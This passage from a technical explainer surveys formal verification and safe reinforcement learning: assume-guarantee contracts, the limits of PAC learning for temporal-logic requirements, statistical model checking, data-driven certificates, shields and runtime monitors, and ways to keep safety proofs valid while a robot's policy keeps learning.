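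Farrell and colleagues describe similar monitoring of the spacecraft arm that grasps debris. The monitors detected deliberately introduced faults and showed that some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation did not match the limits of the physical hardware.

Engineers still have to decide what the system should do after an alarm. Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping a robot doesn't always make it safe, since it may stop in a dangerous place. If the corridor robot stops in the doorway, for example, somebody may shut the door on it.

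### Contracts between components

An **assume-guarantee contract** applies the same "if … then" form to one component. It consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a run satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. Engineers can combine the contracts of several components into a single contract for the whole system.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove a contract in the proof-checking language Lean, test it in simulations that use Scenic programs, or assume it with a stated probability, for instance when a manufacturer guarantees a part.

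One case study is a car with automatic emergency braking, which must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. Its main contracts are:

- The perception system reports the distance to within a given error.
- The control system brakes fully if the reported distance is too short for the current speed.
- The brakes slow the car by a given amount when fully applied.

A Lean proof shows that these contracts, together with one for an accurate speed reading, imply the requirement for the whole car.

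The perception system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's only if there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. If the true distance is 20 m and the sensors report 19.8, 20.3 and 45 m, the median is 20.3 m. When two readings are accurate to within a given error, so is the median, whatever the third reading is. The perception contract therefore needs no testing when both the radar's and the laser's conditions hold.

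These conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it established with 99.8% confidence that the car meets the requirement in at least 94.59% of runs. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must keep a minimum distance from the wall and the ground, but must also move closer whenever it is far enough away, so a drone that never moves would fail. The sensor and flight guarantees covered 53% of the situations, which let the tool cover about twice as many in the same time. The upper limit on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, at 99.9% confidence.

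Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. The tool generates the statements to prove and checks every proof, so a mistake by Claude Code can't produce a false guarantee.

Vin and colleagues simplified both case studies. A guarantee that allows failures in up to 5.41% of runs would be far too weak for real brakes. The results also depend on the manufacturers' guarantees and cover only finite runs in a simulator. The simulated surroundings can respond to the system, but only in programmed ways. If other drivers learn that the car always brakes for them and start cutting in more often, the guarantee no longer covers the traffic the car drives in.

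## What can be guaranteed from a finite amount of experience

Engineers have to use a limited number of observations to estimate how often people will shut the corridor door, and so does a robot that learns its own policy. The guarantees engineers can give depend on those observations and on what else they are willing to assume.

Yang and colleagues proved that, from observations alone, a learner in an unknown environment can guarantee near-best performance only for requirements that are always decided within a fixed number of steps. This kind of guarantee is called **probably approximately correct**, or PAC. The owner chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. After N trial steps, the algorithm outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the requirement and the number of states and actions,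 but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two environments that differ only in a rare event. In a corridor version, the robot stands at a shut door with a green button and a red button, and must press one at every step. Most presses do nothing, but in building 1 each press of the green button has a probability p of opening the door permanently, and each press of the red button has the same probability of jamming it permanently. In building 2 the buttons' effects are swapped.

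Suppose a robot must eventually open a door, and which of two buttons is correct depends on which of two buildings it is in. If the robot knows the building, it can press the correct button repeatedly and open the door with probability one. If it always presses the wrong button, it jams the door with probability one. Yang and colleagues show that any policy's probabilities of success in the two buildings add up to one, so no policy can succeed with probability above one half in both.

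To tell the buildings apart, the learner has to see the door open or jam at least once. If p is 10⁻⁹ and the learner presses a million times, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%.

In the other 99.9% of cases, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the buildings and can only guess. To have a 95% chance of being right in either building, it needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) presses, which is about 2.3 billion for δ = 0.05. But it doesn't know p, and any number of presses N fixed in advance is too few if p is small enough.

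The requirement "never jam the door" fails in the same two buildings for the same reason. Learning therefore depends on whether the requirement has a fixed horizon, not on whether it is a safety or a liveness requirement, although that difference matters a great deal for proofs and tests.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL requirement without a fixed horizon. Each such requirement has a loop that gives one verdict if repeated forever but can still give the opposite verdict if the system leaves it after any number of rounds. For "keep delivering forever", the loop is a round trip, and a breakdown after any number of trips can still end the deliveries. A rare event that determines whether the robot stays in the loop then has the same role as the buttons.

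At about the same time, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved the weaker result that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety requirements. The proof relies on a single safety requirement that no algorithm can learn, so it does not establish which others are learnable.

Neither result means that learning usually fails. Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm on small examples, including one like the two buildings. With enough samples, the algorithms found near-optimal policies, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell from 10% to 0.1%. Without knowing p, the owner can't tell whether the robot has practised enough.

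### Why a deadline helps

Suppose the requirement is only that the robot doesn't jam the door within 600 steps. If p is 10⁻⁹, a robot that presses the wrong button every time jams the door with a probability of about 6 in 10 million. The learner still can't tell the buildings apart, but either policy is good enough.

The wrong button raises the risk over 600 steps by more than one percentage point only if p is above about 1 in 60,000. In that case, the learner can identify the wrong button with 95% probability after about 180,000 presses. Over an unlimited run, however, a difference too small to detect can determine the outcome.

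Yang and colleagues prove that every requirement with a fixed horizon is learnable in this sense, although their bound on the number of samples grows very quickly with the length of the formula.

### Checking a finished policy

The theorem is about finding a good policy, but checking a fixed policy runs into a similar obstacle. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a coin. Repeated tossing eventually produces heads with probability one if the coin can land heads at all, and with probability zero if it can't. No finite number of tails shows which is true.

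Suppose the corridor robot completes a million steps without hitting the door. If its failure rate is constant and its steps are independent, the rule of three puts that rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step with 95% confidence. The table shows how likely a robot with a failure rate of exactly 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step is to crash later.

| Further steps | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
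| 100,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

These are worst cases, and the robot's real failure rate may be zero. But after a million clean steps, engineers still can't tell a robot that never crashes from one that will probably crash within the next million. To keep the upper limit on the risk below 1%, they need about 300 clean steps of testing for every step of planned operation. A robot that will work for a year therefore needs about 300 robot-years of testing without a crash.

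Data can settle some "eventually" requirements. If engineers know that the door opens with the same probability at every step, seeing it open once shows that this probability isn't zero, so with probability one the door will keep opening.

### Assuming a smallest probability

One way around the theorem is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, such as 0.001. If engineers then try an action in some state 3,000 times and never see a particular outcome, they can rule that outcome out with 95% confidence. Kueffner and colleagues describe a check that covers all unseen outcomes together. It calculates a lower bound on the probability of each outcome seen so far. Once these bounds add up to more than 0.999, any other outcome would have a probability below 0.001, which the assumption rules out.

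The assumption is reasonable for some systems. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, where scientists typically know bounds on the rates, but they note that such a limit is hard to find for error rates. In the corridor, a limit of 0.001 would rule out a person shutting the door at the critical moment on one trip in 10,000, and therefore the crash that engineers were looking for.

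*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) shows what a learner can achieve without knowing a lower limit on the smallest probability. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that this probability is 1/2ᵏ and also sets ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. Once the assumed value is low enough, each stage's policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. There is a gap in value between the best simple policies and the next best, so once ε is smaller than that gap, a policy within ε of the best must be optimal.

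Therefore, with probability one, every policy after some stage is optimal. For the two buildings with p = 10⁻⁹, the guess is low enough from stage 30 onwards. But the learner can't identify this stage, so the robot's owner never gets a guarantee about its current policy.

### Discounting the future

Discounting later rewards gives the problem an approximate horizon and makes PAC guarantees possible, but it also changes the requirement. Suppose a crash costs 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. A policy that crashes with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶ at each step then has an expected cost of about

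3 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.0003.

A policy that never crashes costs 0, so the two look almost equally good, although one of them is certain to crash eventually.

A discount factor closer to 1 gives future rewards more weight. Yang and colleagues note that, for some methods, a factor close enough to 1 makes the learned policy optimal for the original LTL requirement. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes one algorithm whose discount factor depends on assumptions about the environment, and reports that many researchers use finite-horizon versions of LTL instead.

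### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Engineers can also keep the requirement and carry their uncertainty through the calculation. A **robust MDP** has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones, and its analysis looks for the worst case in that set. In an **interval MDP**, the set consists of a range for each probability. Kueffner and colleagues describe the usual method as a loop:

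1. Sample the system and count how often each transition occurs.
2. Calculate a range for each transition probability.
3. Solve the interval MDP for the lowest and highest possible results.
4. If these are too far apart, collect more samples and repeat.

For example, suppose engineers observe the door at 1,000 steps and find it open at 250. A standard formula gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), or 0.043 for 95% confidence, so the probability p that the door is open is between 0.207 and 0.293. A full delivery cycle takes 16 + 2/p steps on average, or between 22.8 and 25.7 steps. This assumes that people don't change their habits. Kueffner and colleagues leave systems with changing probabilities to future work.

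The same method gives no useful answer for "never hit the door". After a million steps without a crash, the probability of a crash at each step is between 0 and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The robot never crashes if that probability is exactly zero, and is certain to crash eventually if it is not, so the chance of meeting the requirement is between 0% and 100%. To narrow this range, engineers need to know which transitions are impossible. For example, a latch that holds the door still would let them remove the crash from the model.

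Kueffner and colleagues also found an error in most earlier work of this kind. The correctness proofs treated each range as if it were the only one calculated, but a range that is right 95% of the time at any one moment is less likely to be right at every moment. A procedure that stops when the range is narrow enough may therefore stop at a wrong one. Kueffner and colleagues proved that, for common types of range, the chance that every range in an endless series is right can be zero. They could not find an existing tool that reliably fails in practice, because the tools use a very cautious formula.

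Their solution is a **confidence sequence**, a series of ranges that have a 95% probability of all being correct, however long the series gets. Several of these sequences use Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the supermartingale monitor described earlier. On a set of benchmark models, their best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method did best on each model, while the only earlier method they consider sound needed 50 times as many.

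### Knowing how the system moves

Engineers often know something about how a machine moves even when they don't have its equations. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles on verification from data and divides the guarantees into three types. Some are statistical, some rely on a limit to how abruptly the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states, and some use other known structure.

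A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly a quantity can change between nearby states. Suppose engineers measure that a candidate barrier certificate falls by 0.02 in one step from a sampled state. If they know that this one-step change varies by at most 0.1 per metre between states, the certificate can't rise in one step from any state within 0.2 m of the sample. Twenty-five samples, 0.4 m apart, then cover a 10 m corridor. If the certificate also separates the starting states from the bad ones, the system is safe forever, because the samples and the bound together show that the certificate can't rise in a step from any state.

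This is consistent with the theorem because the Lipschitz bound is knowledge about the environment that Yang and colleagues' learner doesn't have. The bound limits how much the behaviour can change between samples. If engineers estimate it from the same samples, they may miss a small region where the behaviour changes suddenly, such as a patch of wet floor.

The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of variables. At the same spacing, two variables need 625 samples and twelve need about 6 × 10¹⁶. Other structure in the system can reduce the number of samples needed. For example, if a faster robot always needs more room to stop, a test at top speed also covers all lower speeds.

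### A certificate from 1,000 runs

A solver checked the neural certificates described earlier against every possible step of a known circuit. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) trains a network as a certificate using only recorded runs, without the system's equations.

For a safety requirement over T steps, the certificate assigns lower values to starting states than to unsafe ones, as a barrier certificate does. Unlike with a barrier certificate, the value may rise at each step of a run, but by less than 1/T of the gap between the highest value at a starting state and the lowest value at an unsafe state, so the run can't reach an unsafe state within T steps. This condition is easier to meet, but the guarantee covers only those T steps.

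Training adjusts the network until it meets these conditions on the recorded runs. To bound the chance that a new run breaks them, Rickard and colleagues look for a small subset of the runs from which the same training procedure would produce the same certificate. If 10 runs out of 1,000 are enough, the other 990 serve almost as a fresh test. The bound gets weaker as the required subset gets larger.

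The test used a system with two variables and 1,000 runs of 100 steps each. The table shows the average upper limits on the probability that a new run fails, at 99.999% confidence. The direct method only checks whether each recorded run met the requirement.

| Requirement | Limit with a certificate | Limit from direct checking | Time to train the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 2.6% | 1.1% | 4.4 hours |
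| Avoid an unsafe region | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Reach the target and avoid the region | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4.1 hours |

Direct checking gave a tighter limit in a few seconds, so it is better for an engineer who only wants to know the risk. The difference was larger when Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe region so that some runs entered it. About 1.3% of runs then failed, and the limits were 38.7% with a certificate and 3.8% from direct checking. They value the certificate mainly as a step towards designing controllers from data.

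Rickard and colleagues also compared their method with one that uses Lipschitz bounds to cover every starting state. For a model of an electric motor, the Lipschitz method needed 257,149 samples to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that no run within the time window is unsafe. With 1,000 samples, their own method could only limit the risk of an unsafe run to 1% at the same confidence. The sample counts are not directly comparable, because their samples are whole runs and the Lipschitz method's are single steps. On a system with four variables, the Lipschitz method could not give a useful guarantee even with 10¹⁹ samples, while theirs limited the risk to about 2% with 1,000.

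The statistical limits apply to new runs of the same length whose starting states come from the same distribution as those of the recorded runs, so they don't cover a robot that works all day without returning to a random starting state every 100 steps. Even if the robot did return to one, a 4.4% risk per run would allow a 99% chance of at least one failure in 100 runs.

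## Keeping a guarantee while the system goes on learning

When a robot keeps adjusting its network after a proof, the proof no longer covers the network in use. For example, the toy network from earlier never scored above 1, and the robot drives forward only when the score is above 1.5. If learning raises both of the network's output weights from 1 to 1.6, a sensor error of 1 produces a score of 1.6, and the robot drives forward.

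Engineers can respond in four ways, which differ in what they hold fixed while the policy changes.

| Answer | What stays fixed | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and recheck | The policy, between releases | One released version |
| Restrict the actions | A shield around the policy | Every policy the robot could learn |
| Carry the proof along | Most of an existing certificate | The changed system, often with a weaker guarantee |
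| Verify the update rule | The rule that changes the policy | Every policy the rule can produce |

All four still depend on a model of the environment or on data about it.

### Freeze and recheck

The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to stop the robot from learning while it works. It only records its experience, and engineers use the recordings to train a copy of its network. The copy replaces the old network only if a verification tool proves that the copy meets the requirements.

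CORA took between two seconds and seven minutes to verify the small navigation controllers from the 2026 competition. Engineers could easily repeat that check before every weekly release, but not for a robot that adjusts its network ten times a second.

Aviation regulators draw a similar line. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish training before they enter service, but not those that learn in operation. Neither document is binding, but both fit certification, in which an authority approves a particular design.

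Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it every few months and release a new version only if it still finds enough of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

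The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically. In effect, the FDA approves a procedure for changing the device as well as the device. The evidence comes from tests, however, so it supports a statistical claim about each new version rather than a proof.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training first and verifying later "computationally brittle" for agents that must continually adapt. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse delivery agent finds a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model rates the route as safe because the agent has never encountered the forklifts there. The route would also pass a weekly check against the same model, so the environment model needs rechecking along with the policy.

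### A shield around the learner

Engineers can instead let the policy change freely and restrict its actions. A **shield** is a verified component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

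To build a shield, engineers treat the system and its environment as opponents in a game. Suppose a faster corridor robot can move zero, one or two cells per step, and can change its speed by at most one cell per step each time. The latch holds the door still during a move, but people can open or shut the door between moves. For the outward trip, the method works backwards from a collision:

1. Mark every state in which the robot will hit the door whatever it does next. There is only one: the robot is in cell 5, it moved two cells in the last step, and the door is shut. It can't go slower than one cell per step, so it hits the door.
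2. Mark every state from which people can force the robot into a marked state, and repeat until no new states appear. Here there are none, because the robot can always slow down in time.
3. In every unmarked state, allow only the actions that avoid the door and can't lead to a marked state, whatever people do with the door.

A robot moving at one cell per step may therefore speed up in cell 2. It reaches cell 4 at two cells per step, and if the door is shut it can slow down and stop in cell 5. In cell 3 the shield stops it from speeding up, even if the door is open, because the robot would reach cell 5 at two cells per step and somebody might then shut the door.

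The proof doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so the guarantee would still hold if the robot replaced its whole network. For a robot with continuous motion, the braking rule from earlier can serve as the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve can close again. It also prevents an open valve from closing until the level reaches four litres, because the tank could lose three litres before the valve can reopen. The learner learns to save energy within these limits, and its designers don't need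 to know in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield of this kind always leaves the learner at least one action and that the system never violates the requirement, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

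They tested shields in four settings:

- **A robot in two grid worlds.** Without a shield, the robot collected penalties for collisions and for staying on bombs. With one, it collected none and tended to learn faster. Building the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds.
- **A simulated car driving around a block.** Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed.
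- **The Atari game *Seaquest*.** The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and didn't change how well the agent learned to play.
- **The water tank.** Learners reached the best policy with and without a shield, but considerably sooner with one.

A shield can speed up learning because each time it blocks an action, the learner learns about both that action and its replacement. But a learner behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, since it isn't penalized for choosing them. In that case, the shield has to stay in place after training.

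The shields in these experiments had good models. In the grid worlds the model was exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one nobody can know which actions are unsafe. If the environment stops matching the model, for example because somebody removes the latch from the corridor door, the guarantee no longer holds.

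*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Fulton and Platzer for cases where the environment does something the model rules out. Until that happens, the learner must choose among verified actions. Afterwards it may also choose other actions, but its training steers it back towards states that the model describes. This lowers the risk, but there is no guarantee until the learner is back in such a state.

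### Shields that learn too

A shield can also start with a cautious model and loosen its restrictions as data arrives. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a control rule safe once, with symbols in place of unknown quantities, and let the system fill in bounds on those quantities as it runs. One of their examples is a train whose exact braking and motor responses to commands are not known beforehand.

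The same approach could apply to the corridor robot's brakes. Suppose its engineers know only that the brakes slow it by at least 0.5 m/s every second. At 2 m/s, the braking rule requires 4.62 m of clear space ahead before the robot may accelerate. If measurements show that the brakes slow it by at least 0.8 m/s every second, the required distance falls to 2.96 m, and at 1.0 it falls to the earlier 2.41 m. The proof doesn't change, because it holds for any correct lower bound on the braking.

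Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge only enlarge the set of safe states. Otherwise a robot could find out, while moving at full speed, that it had been unsafe for some time. Because the measurements contain random errors, each bound and the overall guarantee hold only with a chosen probability.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for environments with unknown probabilities. They sample every action in every state many times and calculate a range for each probability, as in the interval models described earlier. The shield then assumes the worst values in those ranges.

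Their shield manages a risk budget that has to cover the robot's entire future. Suppose the owners accept a 1% chance that the robot ever crashes, and a short cut has a worst-case crash risk of 0.6%. The shield lets the robot take it once. If the robot survives, a risk of about 0.4% is left, so the shield won't let it simply take the short cut again. If every trip carries some fixed risk that the robot can't avoid, no such shield exists for an unlimited number of trips.

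Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shields with others that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*. Their shields met the required probability in the tests, while the others often fell short with small and moderate samples. Their more cautious shields earned less reward, but the difference shrank as the samples grew. In one version of *Pacman*, small samples left the probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

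Each test used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, so the tests alone can't confirm a low failure rate. The evidence for a low rate comes from the proof, which holds with 95% confidence. The samples came from a simulator, where trying every dangerous action does no harm, so a real robot would need another source of data.

Allowing some risk also creates a problem that more data can't remove. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that a shield for a requirement with an acceptable failure probability can't always be safe and also allow every safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into an east or a west corridor, each with a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the acceptable crash probability is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut only in the east corridor is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only in the west. But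 a shield that allows both of these policies has to allow the shortcut in each corridor, so it also allows a robot that takes it in both and always crashes.

When the robot is about to take the shortcut in the east corridor, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the west. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the shortcut in both corridors, it lets through a robot that always crashes. A shield can still be safe if it allows the shortcut in only one corridor, but somebody has to decide which.

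The same example shows how a shield that learns can go wrong. Suppose the shield updates itself at every step and permits a new action whenever the updated shield would still be safe. In a run that goes east, it permits the eastern shortcut and keeps blocking the western one, and in a run that goes west, it does the opposite. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but a robot that always takes the shortcut crashes every time. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the shield only between runs.

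### Monitors that can only stop the system

This approach does not suit every requirement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a single run and stop the system.

The monitor can enforce only safety properties because it has to decide from the run so far. When it stops the system, it rejects every possible continuation of that run. Every run it rejects therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation could make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. "Keep delivering forever" has no such beginnings, because a robot that has not delivered yet could still do so, and the monitor therefore never has grounds to stop it.

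Even some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the robot. For example, stopping a late robot doesn't make it meet its deadline. Stopping can also come too late. A robot moving at 2 m/s needs about 2 m to stop, so a monitor that waits until the robot is about to hit the door can't prevent the collision. Könighofer and colleagues point out that most conventional monitors have this problem, since they judge the run so far without considering what the environment could force to happen next.

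A shield can choose actions as well as forbid them, so it can make a robot meet a deadline. A requirement such as "after every request, respond within five steps" is called **bounded liveness**. Like any requirement with a deadline, it is a safety property.

The original corridor robot moves one cell at a time. Its owners might require every loaded robot to deliver within 20 steps, not counting steps that it begins in cell 5 in front of a shut door. The shield counts the steps left and allows an action only if the robot will still have enough steps afterwards to make the delivery. A robot that has just loaded a parcel in cell 1 needs nine moves, so the learner has 11 spare steps, which it might use to let people pass or to save battery power. Once the learner has used them, the shield allows only moves towards cell 10, or waiting at the shut door.

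With a similar rule for the return trip, any robot with this shield, whatever it has learned, will keep delivering forever if people keep opening the door. The deadline turns the liveness requirement into one a shield can enforce, and the exception for the shut door makes the deadline achievable.

To do this, the designers had to put a complete delivery rule into the shield, which is easy in a corridor. But learning is usually used for tasks that nobody knows how to program. For such a task, the designers may be able to write a shield that prevents collisions but not one that completes the task.

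### Carrying the proof along

A shield restricts even a policy that would have been safe without it. If engineers have already proved a policy safe, they can instead try to repair the proof each time the policy changes.

Sometimes the old proof has enough margin to still hold after an update. Suppose a certificate falls by at least 0.02 at every step, and each 1 m/s change in the robot's speed command changes the certificate's next value by at most 0.1. The certificate then remains valid after any update that changes every command by less than 0.2 m/s. The engineers still have to prove that the update is that small in every state, but this only requires comparing the old and new networks on a single decision, which the tools described earlier can often do.

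When the margin is too small, a verifier can reuse its earlier work. The toy network needed a split into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. After a small update, the same split will probably work again, so the verifier can start from it instead of searching for one. In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues reported that their tool IVAN, which reuses splits in this way, verified slightly changed ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times as fast on average as a verifier that started from scratch. That helps, but it isn't enough to verify networks that were previously too large.

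Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, reuse a certificate after a change in one known part of the environment. Their example is a robot that moves between nine rooms on slippery floors. For one trip between neighbouring rooms, a neural certificate proves that the robot arrives without hitting a wall with a probability of at least 0.88. The certificate is a function C of the robot's position, with these conditions:

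- C is at most 1 in every starting position.
- C is at least 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, at the walls.
- Until the robot arrives, C falls on average at every step, except where it is already 8.3 or higher.

A quantity that starts at 1, never drops below zero and falls on average has at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 8.3. The 0.88 is the resulting lower bound on the probability that it stays below 8.3.

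Now suppose somebody spills water in a nearby room, and nobody knows how the robot will move there. If m is the lowest value of C in that room, the robot enters the room with a probability of at most 1/m. Even if every visit ends badly, the robot still succeeds with a probability of at least

min(0.88, 1 − 1/m).

In the example this gives 0.70, so m is about 3.3. If m is below 1, the certificate proves nothing after the change. Finding a safe lower limit for m requires only a bound on the certificate's output in the affected room, not retraining or a model of the wet floor.

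Lutz and colleagues tested this on 63 combinations of a trip and a changed room. Training and verifying a new certificate took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of the computation. They also combined the trips into longer routes. After the spill, the guarantee for the original route across the building fell to zero, but the software found another route with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.33. The table gives the average guarantee for the whole journey when the conditions in one of seven rooms become unknown.

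| Method | Changed room next to the target | Other rooms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Retrain, starting from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Train a new certificate from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

VeRecycle does about as well as retraining, except when the changed room is next to the target. Retraining is clearly better in that case. The guaranteed probabilities are low because each is the product of the probabilities for several trips.

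These experiments changed the environment and kept the policy fixed, but the argument also covers a robot that learns in a fixed environment, provided its policy changes only in a known region. The robot could use its verified network everywhere except in one room, where it is free to learn, and the formula would give an upper bound on the damage that any behaviour in that room could do. But an ordinary training step adjusts weights that affect the network's output almost everywhere, so engineers would have to design the learning part to be separate from the verified network.

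### Checking the certificate during operation

A certificate has to hold everywhere to cover every run, but a single run visits only a tiny part of the possible states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate as the system runs, and only where the system could go next. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid over six variables has a trillion points, while a similar grid along one path has about 100.

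At each step, the monitor calculates every state the system could reach in the next few seconds. If some of these are unsafe, it checks whether the certificate's boundary, which is supposed to separate the safe region from the unsafe one, holds in the part the system could reach. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm, and a simpler, verified backup controller can take over. Engineers call a system with this kind of backup a **Simplex architecture**.

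The monitor needs the equations of motion and the limits on the commands, such as the maximum thrust, to predict the reachable states. It does not need the policy, so the policy can change from one step to the next without making the prediction wrong.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within a safe region. When they checked the certificates in advance, two small ones passed, after 50 and 253 seconds. One with eight layers of 16 neurons was still undecided after two hours, and one with 16 such layers failed. The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite's controller issues a command every 100 milliseconds.

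With the undecided certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in five of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead covers more states that the satellite could reach but mostly won't, so an alarm doesn't mean that the satellite was about to leave the safe region.

The guarantee therefore covers the next few seconds, and that window moves forward as the system runs. After an alarm, the system stays safe only if the backup can act in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that it may not if the system is already close to the edge of the safe region. Looking two seconds ahead would be enough for the corridor robot at 1 m/s, since it can stop within one second, but an aircraft that can't stop needs a backup that can fly it to safety.

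### Proving that every update is safe

The last of the four answers applies invariants to learning. Engineers treat the policy's weights as part of the system's state and each update as a step. If the first policy is safe and every permitted update to a safe policy produces another safe policy, all later policies are safe.

One way to keep a guarantee during learning is to limit what the learner can choose from. A **Lyapunov function** is a certificate of stability. It measures how far a system is from the state where it should settle, and it falls at every step until the system gets there. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Perkins and Barto in which the agent learns when to switch between several controllers, rather than learning the commands themselves. Engineers have already proved these controllers stable, and they are safe to use in any order.

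Suppose the corridor robot has three controllers for driving to its charger: a fast one, a quiet one and one that saves power. Each reduces the distance to the charger by at least 0.1 m per step. From 20 m away, the robot arrives within 200 steps however it switches between them, so it can keep learning which to use. This guarantees progress as well as safety, whereas a shield against collisions guarantees only safety. The guarantee holds because all three controllers reduce the same quantity. If one reduced the distance and another reduced the remaining battery charge, the robot could switch back and forth without arriving.

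The learner can only combine existing controllers in new ways. Other methods let it change the policy itself but accept an update only if a Lyapunov condition still holds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the guarantees of these methods depend either on accurate safety estimates and linear approximations, or on a known Lyapunov function, which is hard to construct in practice.

Delgrange proposes building on another update rule, **safe policy improvement**. The agent keeps every model of the environment that fits its data, and accepts a new policy only if it can show that the policy does at least as well as the old one under all of those models. In the warehouse, the agent would reject the short cut as long as there were forklifts on it in any of those models.

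The chance of at least one mistake grows with every update the agent accepts under this rule. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and so on, but later updates would then need more and more evidence. Permitted losses also add up. If each update may lower the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, 100 updates can lower it by 10 points.

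The method also compares each policy only with the one before, so a poor starting policy may stay poor. According to Delgrange, safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and works mainly when the environment has a limited number of states. Researchers have proved similar theorems for deep networks, but these haven't yet led to practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

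### Systems that rewrite themselves

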